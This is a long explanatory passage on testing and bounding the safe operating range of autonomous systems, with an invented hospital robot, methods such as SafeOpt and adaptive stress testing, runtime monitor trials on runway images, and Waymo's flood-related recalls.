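Four such tests, at 125, 375, 625 and 875 lux, can cover the whole range from 0 to 1,000 lux. Every light level is then within 125 lux of a test, so a gap of 0.5 metres in each test is enough. Counting bins also uses one test to represent a whole interval, but here the assumption is stated as a number, which people can challenge.

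The number of tests grows quickly with the number of variables. Four values for each of six variables make 4⁶, or 4,096, tests, which would take nearly three days at one a minute. That is enough only if the largest single change is all that matters. If the effects of darkness, wetness and the other four variables add up, they must share the same 0.6 metres, which leaves only 0.1 metres for each. The light levels would then have to be 50 lux apart instead of 250, with the other variables divided just as finely. That makes 20⁶, or 64 million, tests, which would take about 122 years.

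The inferred safe region also depends on L. Tests can establish only a minimum for L, because the slope between two tested points could be steeper than any measured so far. The steepest change the team measured was 0.0006 metres per lux, so setting L at 0.004 looks cautious, but the tests can't prove that it is high enough.

### SafeOpt

Researchers often estimate the margin at untested states with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that fits a curve to the test results. For each state x, it gives an estimated margin μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), which measures the uncertainty of that estimate and grows with distance from the tested states.

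SafeOpt, an algorithm from 2015, uses these estimates to choose the steps of an envelope expansion. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, set out how it works. The user supplies some states already known to be safe, a minimum margin h and the constant L. The algorithm calculates a pessimistic margin for each state:

ℓ(x) = μ(x) − β × σ(x)

where β sets how pessimistic to be. It then adds a new state x′ to the safe set if some state x already in the set satisfies

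ℓ(x) − L × (distance from x to x′) ≥ h

From this set, it picks the states that might extend the set or give the best performance, then tests the most uncertain one. It updates the curve with the result and repeats the process.

Suppose the estimate for the robot at 200 lux is 0.60 metres with a standard deviation of 0.05, β is 2, and the hospital requires a gap of at least 0.2 metres. The pessimistic margin is 0.50 metres, which is 0.30 metres more than required. Dividing this excess by 0.004 gives 75 lux, so the safe set runs from 125 to 275 lux. This range is narrower than the 50 to 350 lux calculated earlier because it allows for noisy measurements and the required gap.

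In theory, SafeOpt avoids every unsafe test with a probability the user chooses. But the correct β depends on a measure of how irregular the true curve is, which users rarely know. Fiedler and colleagues found that, as far as they could tell, every implementation used a guess, such as β = 2. To see whether guessing matters, they generated an artificial curve, gave SafeOpt a slightly cautious value of L, and ran it 10,000 times from random safe starting points. It made unsafe tests in 2,862 of those runs.

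Fiedler and colleagues propose a version whose safety depends on knowing L, but not on knowing how irregular the curve is. The review *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) notes that finding an upper limit for L is "not trivial". Estimating L by experiment is circular, since the experiments would themselves have to be safe. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015), which deals with small drones, drops L and relies on the Gaussian process alone. Both versions still require some advance knowledge of the system, and the 2026 review cites a case in which wrong settings for the Gaussian process led to safety violations.

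### Learning safe settings for a phone network

*Causal Online Learning of Safe Regions in Cloud Radio Access Networks* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026) applies a related method to a working 5G test network. The network's base stations run as software on shared servers. Giving them too little processor time slows data too much, and giving them too much wastes power. The researchers called a setting safe if data rates stayed above 5 megabits per second and power stayed below 95 watts for 20 measurement periods, or about five minutes.

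The researchers first recorded the network for 168 hours while the processor allocation varied between 0.6 and 1.0 cores. They used a Gaussian process, combined with a diagram of which variables affect which, to infer an initial safe region from the recordings. The algorithm then tried new allocations between 0.3 and 3 cores. The safe region grew quickly and then levelled off, but several of the trials were unsafe. For another setting, which controls when phones move to a neighbouring cell, the recordings already covered the full range, and the algorithm ran almost no unsafe trials. The hospital could similarly record a range of conditions by varying the corridor lights during a supervised trial, instead of recording for a month at one brightness.

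In a simpler simulated problem, the method needed 6 unsafe trials, while two reinforcement-learning methods, which learn by trial and error, needed more than 60,000. The comparison somewhat favors the new method, because the other two were designed to find the best way of running a system, not to map its safe region. The thresholds used on the testbed were also lenient. They may be reasonable when a mistake slows a download, but they are too low when a mistake could break someone's hip. A setting had to meet the requirements with a probability of only 80%, and the algorithm needed only 70% confidence.

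### Mapping the edge in a simulator

In a simulator, a collision costs nothing, so testers can look for the edge of the safe region directly. Statisticians call this level-set estimation, because the edge is the set of states where the margin equals some level θ. One common rule, called Straddle, gives each possible test a score:

score(x) = 1.96 × σ(x) − |μ(x) − θ|

The next test is the one with the highest score, and scores are highest for states that are both uncertain and close to the edge. Suppose θ is 0.2 metres. If the estimated gap at 60 lux is 0.25 metres with a standard deviation of 0.10, the score is about 0.15. If the estimate at 300 lux is 0.66 metres with a standard deviation of 0.03, the score is −0.40, so the simulator should try 60 lux next.

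Gaussian-process methods can do poorly where the real margin jumps, because they usually fit a smooth curve even there. In *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models*, Betti, Chatzi and Tiso (2026) simulate a disc that rolls over two valleys and settles in one of them. A tiny change in its launch speed can change which valley it settles in. They varied the speed, the friction and the bounciness of the walls, and allowed 250 simulations. Straddle never reached an F1 score of 0.97 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). In a four-variable model of a genetic switch, Gaussian-process methods never reached even 0.95, whatever the starting sample.

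Methods that used only whether each test passed or failed did better in both cases. Testers should still record the size of the margin, since it gives early warning during envelope expansion. But where behaviour changes abruptly, they may locate the edge of the safe region more accurately from passes and failures alone.

Betti and colleagues' method moves along the border it has already found and spreads new tests evenly over it. They acknowledge that it has no obvious way to find a separate region. For example, it could precisely map the robot's failures in dim corridors but miss another group in bright sunlight.

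### Searching for likely failures

Engineers use adaptive stress testing to look for failures instead of mapping the whole edge of the safe region. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) describes the method and its use on a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system. A reinforcement-learning program controls the surroundings in a simulator, such as the movements of other aircraft, and searches for the most likely sequence of events that ends in a near miss. The program doesn't need access to the tested system's internal workings.

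Stress testing looks for the most likely failure, while falsification looks for any failure. Suppose the hospital's robot hits a patient who steps out (1 trip in 100) just as the lights fail (1 in 10,000). If these events are independent, they coincide on one trip in a million. Suppose the robot also hits a patient in a dark gown in a dim corridor, which happens on one trip in 5,000. Falsification could stop after finding the first kind of collision, but a successful stress test would report the second, which is 200 times as likely.

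*Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to ships. A program steers several other vessels towards a ship that runs collision-avoidance software. Training rewards the program for creating chances of interception and penalizes abrupt turns, so that the other vessels move plausibly. Because the program can observe only part of the simulation, it also retains information from earlier observations. After training, it could create problems for the ship in new encounters and against a different version of the avoidance software. An operator could therefore reuse such a program to retest each software update.

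The failures that adaptive stress testing finds may not be useful, though. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) report in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that the original method tends to find crashes that no driver could avoid, and to find the same kinds repeatedly. They added knowledge about driving to the rewards and found a wider variety of failures. *ScenePilot* (2026) targets scenarios where a collision is only just physically avoidable and the driving software fails to avoid it. These cases are more useful to developers because they show where the software falls short of what the vehicle could do.

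### Searching along one factor

A simpler way to find the edge of a safe region is to change one factor at a time. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby, 2026) used this method to test seven driving programs in the simulator CARLA. In one experiment, two parked cars narrowed the road from 3.64 metres to nothing in 12 steps, with three runs per program at each step. The simulated car was 1.84 metres wide, and the researchers counted any gap below 2.30 metres as blocked. They estimated the width at which each program attempted the gap half the time, and the width at which it got through without contact half the time.

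| Program | Attempts the gap from | Passes cleanly from | Stops in 12 blocked runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFv6 | 2.82 m | 2.84 m | 12 |
| TF++ | 2.67 m | 2.79 m | 12 |
| HiP-AD | 2.19 m | 2.51 m | 11 |
| BridgeDrive | every width | 2.90 m | 0 |
| SimLingo | every width | 3.38 m | 0 |

As gaps get narrower, TFv6 stops driving through them at almost the same width at which it would start to hit the parked cars. BridgeDrive and SimLingo try to drive through however narrow the gap is, and BridgeDrive once pushed a parked car 55 metres. An operator would need another way to keep those two out of narrow gaps.

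None of the widths in the table is a safe limit, because each program still fails about half the time there. Three runs per step are also too few to set one, since even three passes are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 63%. Results can also vary between identical runs, as when the researchers ran one scenario five times with the same settings and got two different outcomes. The hospital could use a sweep like this to find roughly where the edge is, then run many more tests on the safe side of it.

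### Sudden changes between passed tests

All these methods rely on nearby states producing similar behaviour, or at least on a single boundary between good and bad behaviour. Neural networks aren't guaranteed to have either property. Stefani and colleagues point out that two similar inputs can be far apart in a network's internal representation.

Bulat and colleagues moved a vending machine and two waste bins from the roadside into the lane. TFv6 refused to pass in 20 of its 36 runs, starting with positions where nothing blocked the lane, and the only position at which it passed cleanly every time was the deepest. A tester who assumed that the deepest position was the hardest, and tried only that one, would have concluded that TFv6 could pass the objects at all the others. In another experiment, the researchers placed 14 objects in turn at the same spot, with about 8 metres of free road.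 TFv6 passed 12 of them every time but refused to pass a plastic chair or a vending machine in two runs out of three.

Conventional software can have the same problem. Schäfer and Cichon (2025), in *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes*, tested a simulated shunting locomotive that uses lidar to find obstacles. They put cubes with sides of 0.5 to 3 metres on the track. The locomotive detected the small cubes, but detection became intermittent as the sides approached 2 metres, and it missed the 2.5-metre and 3-metre cubes. The cause was the default settings of the program that groups laser points into objects. Testers who assumed that large obstacles are easier to detect would have tested only the smallest cube.

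Suppose the hospital's robot passes at 100 lux with a gap of 0.5 metres and at 200 lux with a gap of 0.6 metres. Its camera switches to a night mode below 145 lux. From 130 to 145 lux, the night-mode pictures are so noisy that the network misses patients in dark gowns, and the robot hits the dummy. Judging by the two passed tests, the gap appears to change by only 0.001 metres per lux. But between 200 and 145 lux it falls from 0.6 metres to zero, or about 0.011 metres per lux, which is almost three times the assumed limit. The earlier claim that one test covers 50 to 350 lux was therefore false, although the arithmetic was correct.

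Denser testing near the edge would reveal this. SafeOpt's estimated range ended at 125 lux, so the team might test every 10 lux from 100 to 200, and the robot would fail at 130 and 140. Evenly spaced tests find any bad band at least as wide as the spacing. Random tests are less dependable, because a hundred of them spread over the full 1,000 lux would have a 22% chance of missing this band.

The tests would miss a similar band at 600 lux, however, because it is far from the expected edge. Bulat and colleagues' software also concentrates tests where it predicts a change, so it could miss the band too. The team can reduce the risk by testing closely around every point where the software or a sensor changes mode, which the developers should be able to list. It should also compare each pair of neighbouring results with L. If two gaps differ by more than L times the distance between the tests,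 and noise can't explain the difference, the assumed limit is wrong. The limit could still be wrong even if every pair agrees with L.

Once the team has found the switch, it can treat light levels above and below 145 lux as two separate ranges, each with its own tests and its own L.

### From an estimated region to operating limits

An estimated edge is too optimistic as an operating limit, because the robot measures its surroundings imperfectly and takes time to react. The lowest light level above the switch at which the robot passed is 150 lux. Suppose its light sensor can be wrong by 10 lux, and the light can fall by 40 lux in the second the robot needs to notice and slow down as it leaves a bright lobby. The limit should then be

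150 + 10 + 40 = 200 lux

The team should also leave out any part of the region it has barely tested. If it ran 300 tests at this light level on flat floors but only three on ramps, the limit should apply only to flat floors, and the system should stay off ramps until there are more results.

People also have to be able to check a limit. Nurses don't carry light meters, but they can see whether the main corridor lights are on. If a survey shows that those lights always give at least 200 lux, "main lights on" is a better rule than "at least 200 lux", even though it excludes some sunny corridors where the robot would be safe. Operators can accept such losses, and O'Connor makes a similar point about fighter jets, which rarely need to fly at the top speed their designers allowed for.

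No formula determines how much margin is enough. The Alan Turing Institute's *Safety Envelope Testing* lists this among the technique's difficulties, because the right threshold depends on how much risk is tolerable in a particular use. In the hospital, the risk of bumping a patient might justify a different limit from the risk of bumping a trolley.

### Opening one small domain at a time

The hospital needs fewer tests at a time if it approves the building in parts. Koopman and colleagues divide a domain into micro-ODDs, small pieces that each have their own proof, and the same approach works for tests. If the robot is limited at first to flat, dry floors, two of the six variables are fixed, and the grid shrinks from 4,096 tests to 4⁴, or 256. The hospital could open the main corridor by day, then the lift lobby, then the ramps, with new tests before each step.

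Schäfer and Cichon tried this approach with their locomotive. They chose a single task, moving from one track to another in a Munich rail yard, in clear weather around midday. They divided the route into four micro-domains, starting a new one wherever the track layout became more complex. They ran eight variations of the scenarios with seven cube sizes each (counting no cube as one size), for a total of 56 runs.

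Besides the missed cubes, these runs exposed two faults that would have been harder to trace in a larger test. On curves, the locomotive stopped for obstacles on the neighbouring track because its digital map described 1.5 kilometres of track with only 27 points. When no obstacle was present, it ran past its destination because nobody had programmed it to stop there. The researchers needed only a few dozen simulations to learn that the locomotive was not ready for even this small domain.

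Opening a new domain may require retraining the network, and earlier test results may not hold for the retrained version. Bulat and colleagues also tested a warehouse robot on gaps between obstacles, some too narrow to enter. The original network passed cleanly in 40 of 115 runs at passable gaps, and it stopped at the blocked gaps in one of three layouts. Two retrained versions passed more gaps cleanly but never stopped at blocked ones. If the hospital retrains its robot to handle ramps, it therefore has to repeat the boundary tests in the corridors that are already open.

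## Keeping the system inside the range and revising it

The hospital now has limits for its robot, such as a light level of at least 200 lux. These limits protect patients only if something detects that the robot is about to cross one and makes it respond. A component called a runtime monitor does the detecting by checking during operation whether the system is still inside its safe operating range. The fallback is what the system does when it leaves the range, such as slowing, stopping or handing over to a person. The hospital also has to revise the limits when the building, the software or the evidence changes.

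### What a monitor can check

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) divides monitors into three kinds by what they examine. The table applies this division to the invented robot.

| What the monitor examines | Example of an alarm | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Declared conditions | The light sensor reads 150 lux | Anything unlisted, or that no sensor measures |
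| Inputs, compared with the training data | The picture is far blurrier than any training picture | Ordinary-looking pictures that the network gets wrong |
| The network's own behaviour | A person appears and vanishes between frames | Confident, consistent mistakes |

Monitors that check declared conditions use explicit rules, so engineers can verify them like other software. The other two kinds of monitor learn what is normal from data. A monitor that checks a network's behaviour might use the network's confidence scores, the values in its internal layers, or the consistency of its outputs over time.

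These checks can disagree. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a traffic-sign detector in a car built for Europe. A Chinese sign is outside the car's written domain, while a rare European sign is inside it but may not have been learned if only a few training images contain it. The detector may also fail to learn a sign because of the settings its developers chose for training. In that case, a picture of the sign would pass checks against both the domain and the training data, and only the network's behaviour could reveal the mistake.

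An input can also resemble the training data and still be outside the written domain. Dario and colleagues compared 12,212 public training images of runways with their own domain for landing aircraft, found that only 64% were inside it, and discarded the rest. If the hospital's supplier had trained its network partly on pictures from a dim warehouse, the network might recognise people well at 100 lux, but the robot would still have to stay out of corridors that dark until somebody had tested it in them.

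*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) combines the checks for a self-parking car. It gives each condition measurable bands, so that "heavy" rain means at least 0.77 centimetres an hour. A Bayesian network uses the current readings, along with uncertainty about the data and the model, to estimate how likely the car's object detector is to work correctly. The same bad weather can therefore lower that estimate more when the model's uncertainty is already high.

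They also use decision trees to refine the limits from simulated drives, and the results show why people should review limits that software has learned. In their example, one rule excludes speeds above about 44 kilometres per hour, but another accepts speeds above about 57 in the same light if the rain is below a certain rate. There is no obvious physical reason why driving faster would bring a car back inside its range, and the rule may only reflect which simulations the researchers ran.

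### A trial of monitors on runway images

Dario and colleagues tested one monitor of each kind on a neural network that finds the runway in pictures taken during landing and draws a box around it. They trained the network on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 others. It made errors on 20.2% of the test images, either missing the runway or drawing a box that didn't closely match the true one.

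The first monitor compared the aircraft's position and angles with the permitted approach, which allowed, for example, at most 10 degrees of roll. The second measured each picture's brightness, colour saturation, edges and entropy (roughly, how varied its pixels are) and rejected pictures with an extreme value for any of them. For the third, the researchers recorded the network's internal values during correct detections and enclosed them in boxes. The monitor rejected a picture if the values it produced in the network fell outside the boxes.

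The figures below are percentages of all the test images.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 |
| Declared conditions | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 |
| Training data | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 |
| Network's behaviour | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 |

Dario and colleagues emphasise that the monitors complement each other. Together, the three monitors caught nearly half the network's errors, but they rejected 40.8% of all the images to do it. The errors they caught amounted to 9.7% of all the images, compared with the 8.2% that rejecting the same number at random would have caught. Among the images that all three monitors accepted, the network was still wrong 17.7% of the time, compared with 20.2% with no monitor.

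Most of that improvement came from monitoring the network's behaviour. The network was wrong on about 38% of the images this monitor rejected, compared with about 22% for each of the other two monitors, which is barely better than rejecting images at random. A check on declared conditions is still useful, since its purpose is to keep the aircraft where there is evidence of safety, and the network happened to do almost as well outside the permitted approach as inside it. But engineers can't assume that a system is likely to be wrong just because it has left its domain, or likely to be right because it is still inside.

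In a second experiment, the researchers damaged the test images in five ways, each at three levels of severity. The monitor of declared conditions could not detect the damage because the aircraft's position stayed the same. Although the written domain excludes fog, the dataset contained no weather readings for the monitor to check. The results for the other two monitors, again given as percentages of all images, were very uneven.

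| Damage | Network errors | Caught by training-data monitor | Caught by behaviour monitor | Correct results rejected by training-data monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe noise | 81.6 | 81.6 | 4.7 | 18.4 |
| Medium fog | 26.1 | 19.9 | 5.7 | 58.7 |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6 | 6.0 | 6.2 | 13.4 |

The training-data monitor rejected every severely noisy image. The behaviour monitor, which was the best of the three on clean images, missed almost all the errors, probably because the noise distorted the internal values it relies on. Neither did well on frosted blur, where together they caught 11.2 of the 38.6 points. An operator who tested the monitors only on noise would have trusted them far too much.

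Dario and colleagues conclude that their monitors reject too many correct results to be ready for safety-critical use. They deliberately used simple monitors, and better ones exist. The hospital should still ask its supplier for the same three figures (errors caught, errors missed and correct results rejected), measured on pictures from the hospital's own corridors.

### When most alarms are false

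Even a much better monitor gives mostly false alarms if the robot rarely leaves its range. Suppose the hospital's robots make 100,000 trips and leave their range on 1 trip in 1,000. The monitor catches 95% of those trips and gives a false alarm on 1% of the rest. (These figures are invented.)

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the range | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Inside the range | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
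| Total | 1,094 | 98,906 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms, or 8.7%, are correct. Ordinary trips outnumber unusual ones 999 to 1, so even a low rate of false alarms on ordinary trips produces most of the alarms. The monitor is still informative, since an alarm raises the probability that the robot is outside its range from 0.1% to 8.7%.

This limits the choice of fallback. There are about 10.5 false alarms for each genuine one, so a fallback is worthwhile only if it prevents more than 10.5 times as much harm in a genuine case as it causes in a false one. Slowing down easily meets this condition because it delays the robot by only a few seconds. An emergency stop may not if a porter is pushing a bed close behind the robot. At 1,000 trips a day, calling a nurse every time would mean about 11 calls a day, one of them genuine, and the nurses would soon learn to ignore them.

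The hospital can therefore choose a fallback according to the strength of the evidence. The robot might slow down at the first alarm and stop only if a second monitor also raises one. If the second monitor is as good as the first and makes its mistakes independently, about 90 genuine alarms and 10 false ones would lead to a stop, so 90% of the stops would be justified. The robot would fail to stop in about 10 genuine cases instead of 5, but it would have slowed down in about half of those 10. Independence is hard to achieve, because two monitors that use the same dirty camera will tend to be wrong at the same time.

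A false-alarm rate also means little without a unit. The calculation above assumes 1% per trip. If the monitor checked the camera once a second and gave a false alarm on 1% of those checks, a three-minute trip would have an 84% chance of at least one false alarm. The designers could require alarms on three checks in a row, but by then a robot at full speed would have travelled another 3 metres.

### Detecting the edge in time

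An alarm has to come early enough for the fallback to work, even when no sensor measures the declared condition directly. Hawkins and colleagues allow developers to measure a proxy instead. For example, a car's domain may have a maximum rainfall, but its only rain sensor may be the one that controls the wipers. The car can treat the switch to rapid wiping as its limit, because the switch happens before the rain reaches that maximum. They also suggest replacing a complicated boundary with a simpler, more cautious one. A drone that can fly in winds below 15 kilometres per hour with gusts up to 20 might use a single limit of 12.

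Readings near a limit tend to fluctuate. Osborne and Hawkins describe fast-moving clouds that move the light level back and forth across their robot's 11-lux threshold, so the robot keeps changing speed. The usual solution is hysteresis, a stricter limit for returning to the range than for leaving it. The hospital's robot could slow down below 200 lux and speed up again only after ten seconds above 230 lux.

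Osborne and Hawkins also want a secondary monitor to confirm that the fallback has happened. If the robot should have slowed down but its wheels are still turning at the old speed, it needs a stronger response, such as cutting power to the motors.

### Reduced domains and handover

A system that leaves its normal range doesn't always have to stop. In 2018, Colwell and colleagues proposed a restricted operational domain, in which an automated car with a fault may keep driving within tighter limits. Osborne and Hawkins's reduced operational domain model extends this to changes in the surroundings, and to combinations of faults and such changes.

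For the invented robot, the reduced domain might limit it to 0.5 metres per second in dim corridors. At that speed it can stop within 0.28 metres on a dry floor, compared with 1.58 metres from full speed. But slowing down helps only if the robot detects a person in its path. Between 130 and 145 lux, its camera network missed patients in dark gowns altogether, so the robot would hit them at any speed. A reduced domain therefore needs its own tests, and this one would have to exclude those light levels or rely on another sensor.

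If no reduced domain applies, the system needs a minimum-risk manoeuvre, which takes it to the least dangerous state it can still reach. One stage of the guidance by Hawkins and colleagues covers operation outside the domain. In that stage, developers describe the conditions the system might enter, analyse the hazards there, choose a strategy that minimises the risk, and verify that the system carries it out. Sometimes the best strategy is to return to the domain, as when a submersible that has sunk too deep can rise. A car in a snowstorm needs a different strategy because it can't change the weather.

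Handing control to a person carries its own risks. Hawkins and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers who took over an automated car needed about 35 seconds to steer it steadily. At 100 kilometres per hour, the car would travel nearly a kilometre in that time. People are also poor at monitoring a machine that rarely needs intervention, and they lose skills they seldom use. Handovers tend to happen in the hardest conditions, when those skills matter most. A person who misunderstands what the machine is doing may also take over when it was behaving safely.

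Frequent handovers create further risks. The guidance describes a ship that can steer itself only where the channel is wide enough. If the channel's width varies, control would pass repeatedly between the ship and its crew. At each handover, the crew might be unprepared, or confusion over which has control might leave neither steering. A longer route with wider channels might be better.

### Why stopping is not always safe

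Stopping is usually a good minimum-risk manoeuvre for a slow robot in an empty corridor, but not for one blocking a fire door or the only route to an operating theatre. On the hospital's wet 8% ramp, the robot can't stop because its brakes can't overcome gravity. A drone blown out to sea by wind has a similar problem, because landing, its usual response, would destroy it.

A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed what can happen when a whole fleet stops. A substation fire left about 30% of the city without electricity. According to the city's transportation authority, SFCTA, more than 1,500 of Waymo's driverless taxis stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, and people had to retrieve them by hand in at least 63 cases.

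Waymo had planned for broken traffic lights by having its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. The company told Bloomberg that its cars handled 7,000 dark signals successfully on the day of the power failure (*Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure*, 2025). But the cars sometimes send requests to remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go, and Smart Cities Dive, citing a company statement, reports that so many requests arrived at once that Waymo couldn't keep up. *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (Axios, 2025) reports that the failure also affected mobile networks. Waymo later announced an update to give its cars more information about regional power cuts.

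A fallback that works for one car can therefore fail when a thousand cars need it at the same time. The base-rate calculation has the same weakness, because it gives only the average number of alarms. One porter can handle 11 alarms spread over a day, but during a fire evacuation all ten robots might ask for help in the same minute, when every porter is busy moving patients. The hospital could instead have the robots drive to marked bays as soon as the fire alarm sounds, without waiting for a porter. It should test this with all ten robots at once.

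### Waymo's cars and flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour in San Antonio, Texas. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down, and drove into it. Floodwater swept the car into a creek. Waymo describes the incident in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American regulator.

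The car's monitoring detected the danger, but the fallback was faulty. On higher-speed roads, Waymo's software could respond to a flooded lane by slowing without stopping, which does little good if the water is deep enough to carry the car away.

Waymo narrowed its operating range the same day, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. Four days later its safety board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles. No car had to go back to a garage, because Waymo owns them all and applied the restrictions itself. The permanent remedy was still in development, and NHTSA asked for an amended report describing it.

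A month later the temporary one failed in Atlanta. More than two inches of rain fell during the rush hour on 20 May (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, *Waymo resumes robotaxi service in Atlanta after flash flood pause*, 2026), and an empty car drove into a flooded road and got stuck (Claims Journal, 2026). Waymo explained that the car had reached the water before the National Weather Service issued any alert (Transport Topics, *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*). By 25 May the company had suspended service in six cities (Semafor, *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding*, 2026).

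Weather alerts were only one of Waymo's inputs, but they illustrate the risk of using a proxy. The wiper sensor in the guidance is a safe proxy because it reacts before the rain reaches the limit, whereas a flood alert can come after the flood. Weather data also can't reveal a flood that weather didn't cause. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) reports that Waymo did not answer when a reporter asked how its cars would respond to a burst water main. The hospital would make the same mistake if it relied on the cleaners' timetable to keep its robot off wet floors, since a pipe can burst at any hour.

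The newspaper also quotes a passenger whose taxi drove into a flooded church car park while trying to pull over for safety. A staff member had to reverse it out remotely. About 15 minutes later, the taxi entered a flooded road at normal speed. This is one person's account, but it shows that a car needs to check its stopping place as carefully as the road it is leaving.

Other unusual road conditions led to further recalls that year. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed in July, Waymo reported that its cars might drive at speed into freeway construction zones, sometimes because they failed to recognise the zone and sometimes because they prioritised avoiding another hazard. The company changed its software and its operating rules. In November it issued two more recalls, described in Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual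 Traffic Control* (2026). One was for cars that entered closed freeway lanes, and the other was for cars that did not stay stopped when police signalled by hand (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). Together they covered all 4,488 vehicles in the fleet.

A closed lane and a construction zone are similar, so one might expect a single fix to cover both. The causes may have been different, but the sequence of problems resembles that of the second robot in the earlier example, which had many rare weaknesses and improved only slightly each time its developers fixed one. Waymo's overall safety record can be good, as its crash figures suggest, even if its cars keep running into new kinds of problems.

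### Detecting gradual change

Slow changes are easier to miss than a flood, because each of the car's trips looks normal. Hodge and colleagues explain the most common type, covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for each input stays the same. For example, a vision model trained on daytime pictures may have to work at night. The cause can also be inside the machine, such as a camera that has started to blur or software built for Celsius that receives Fahrenheit.

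A basic test for shift compares recent conditions with those in the trial. Suppose 10% of the robot's trips in the trial were on wet floors. In a week of 1,000 trips, the hospital would expect about 100, give or take about 10 by chance. If it records 150, the mix has almost certainly changed. (The chance variation is really somewhat larger, because trips on the same day aren't independent.)

As with the chi-squared test, a significant difference may still be too small to matter, so the hospital also needs to know how large a shift it can accept. Suppose the robot fails on 1 trip in 10,000 on dry floors and 1 in 1,000 on wet ones. If w is the share of trips on wet floors, its overall failure rate is

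(1 − w) × 0.0001 + w × 0.001

This is 0.00019 when w is 10% and 0.000235 when it is 15%. If the hospital accepts no more than 0.00025, w can be at most about 17%. The hospital can tolerate the week with 150 wet trips, but should keep the robot out of some wet corridors if w goes much higher. The calculation assumes that only the mix has changed. If the cleaners have switched to a more slippery product, the failure rate on wet floors is out of date, and counting wet floors won't reveal the change.

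The daily number of monitor alarms can help here, even though most alarms are false. At 1,000 trips a day, the monitor in the earlier example gives about 11 alarms, with a typical variation of about 3. If the share of trips outside the range rose from 0.1% to 2%, there would be about 29. The increase would clearly show that something had changed, even though nobody could tell which alarms were genuine.

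The hospital should keep a record of every alarm, near miss and unfamiliar situation, partly to update its estimate of the missing mass. The new United Nations rules for driverless cars include reporting by manufacturers on vehicles in service. A log of alarms leaves out the cases that the monitor missed, which in the base-rate example are 5 of the 98,906 trips without an alarm. If staff reviewed 100 randomly chosen trips a day, they would find one missed case about every 200 days. Reports from nurses and porters, who see the robot do odd things, would probably reveal these cases much sooner.

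### Expanding to a second hospital

Moving to a new site can suddenly change the mix of conditions the robot meets. Before the robot goes to a second hospital, a porter there can push the sensor trolley around for a month, as was done in the first. The team then lists the pairs of values that appear in the recordings but in none of the tests so far, and tests those first. It also has to weight the failure rates by how often each condition occurs in the new building, since a hospital with twice as many ramps can be more dangerous even if it contains no new conditions.

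Some evidence transfers better than other evidence. The brakes work the same way on the same kind of floor, so the team only has to measure whether the new floors are more slippery. But wall colours, uniforms or lighting that nobody thought to list may affect both the detection network and the monitors. If the second hospital has dark blue corridors, a monitor based on the training pictures might reject most of the camera's images, much as the runway monitor rejected most of the foggy images that the network had handled correctly. The team would then have to decide whether to retrain the network or recalibrate the monitor, and it shouldn't recalibrate merely to stop the alarms.

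The last step before normal service is a supervised trial in the new building. After 300 shifts without a failure, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1% on the failure rate per shift, much weaker than the 0.15% from 2,000 shifts in the first hospital. The second hospital could reasonably start with one flat corridor by day and keep an attendant beside the robot for longer.

Waymo's *Creating an all weather driver* (2025) describes an expansion of this kind, into winter weather. The company's software distinguishes snow, slush and ice from ordinary road, and reduces speed and adjusts braking when it detects less grip. Each car also collects data on the conditions it meets. Adjusting to measured grip is better than relying on a forecast, for the reason seen in Atlanta. However, this is the company's own description, and tests on ice are needed to establish how well the cars recognise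 it.

### Testing again after an update

When developers retrain a network to fix one problem, its behaviour can change anywhere in the range. Comparing total scores can hide this. Suppose the old version passed 4,090 of the hospital's 4,096 grid tests and the new one passes 4,092. If the new version fixed all six old failures, its four failures are all in conditions where the robot used to be safe. The team should compare the versions test by test and treat every new failure as a reason to delay the update or close part of the range.

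The developers may also have to update the monitors when they change the network or its training data. A monitor that relies on a network's internal values works only for that network, so they have to rebuild it after any retraining. They have to update a monitor that compares pictures with the training data whenever they add pictures to that data. Rules about light and slope can stay as they are only if tests show that the limits behind them still hold. For example, a new network might need more light than the old one, which would make the 200-lux limit unsafe even if the light sensor and the rule were working correctly.

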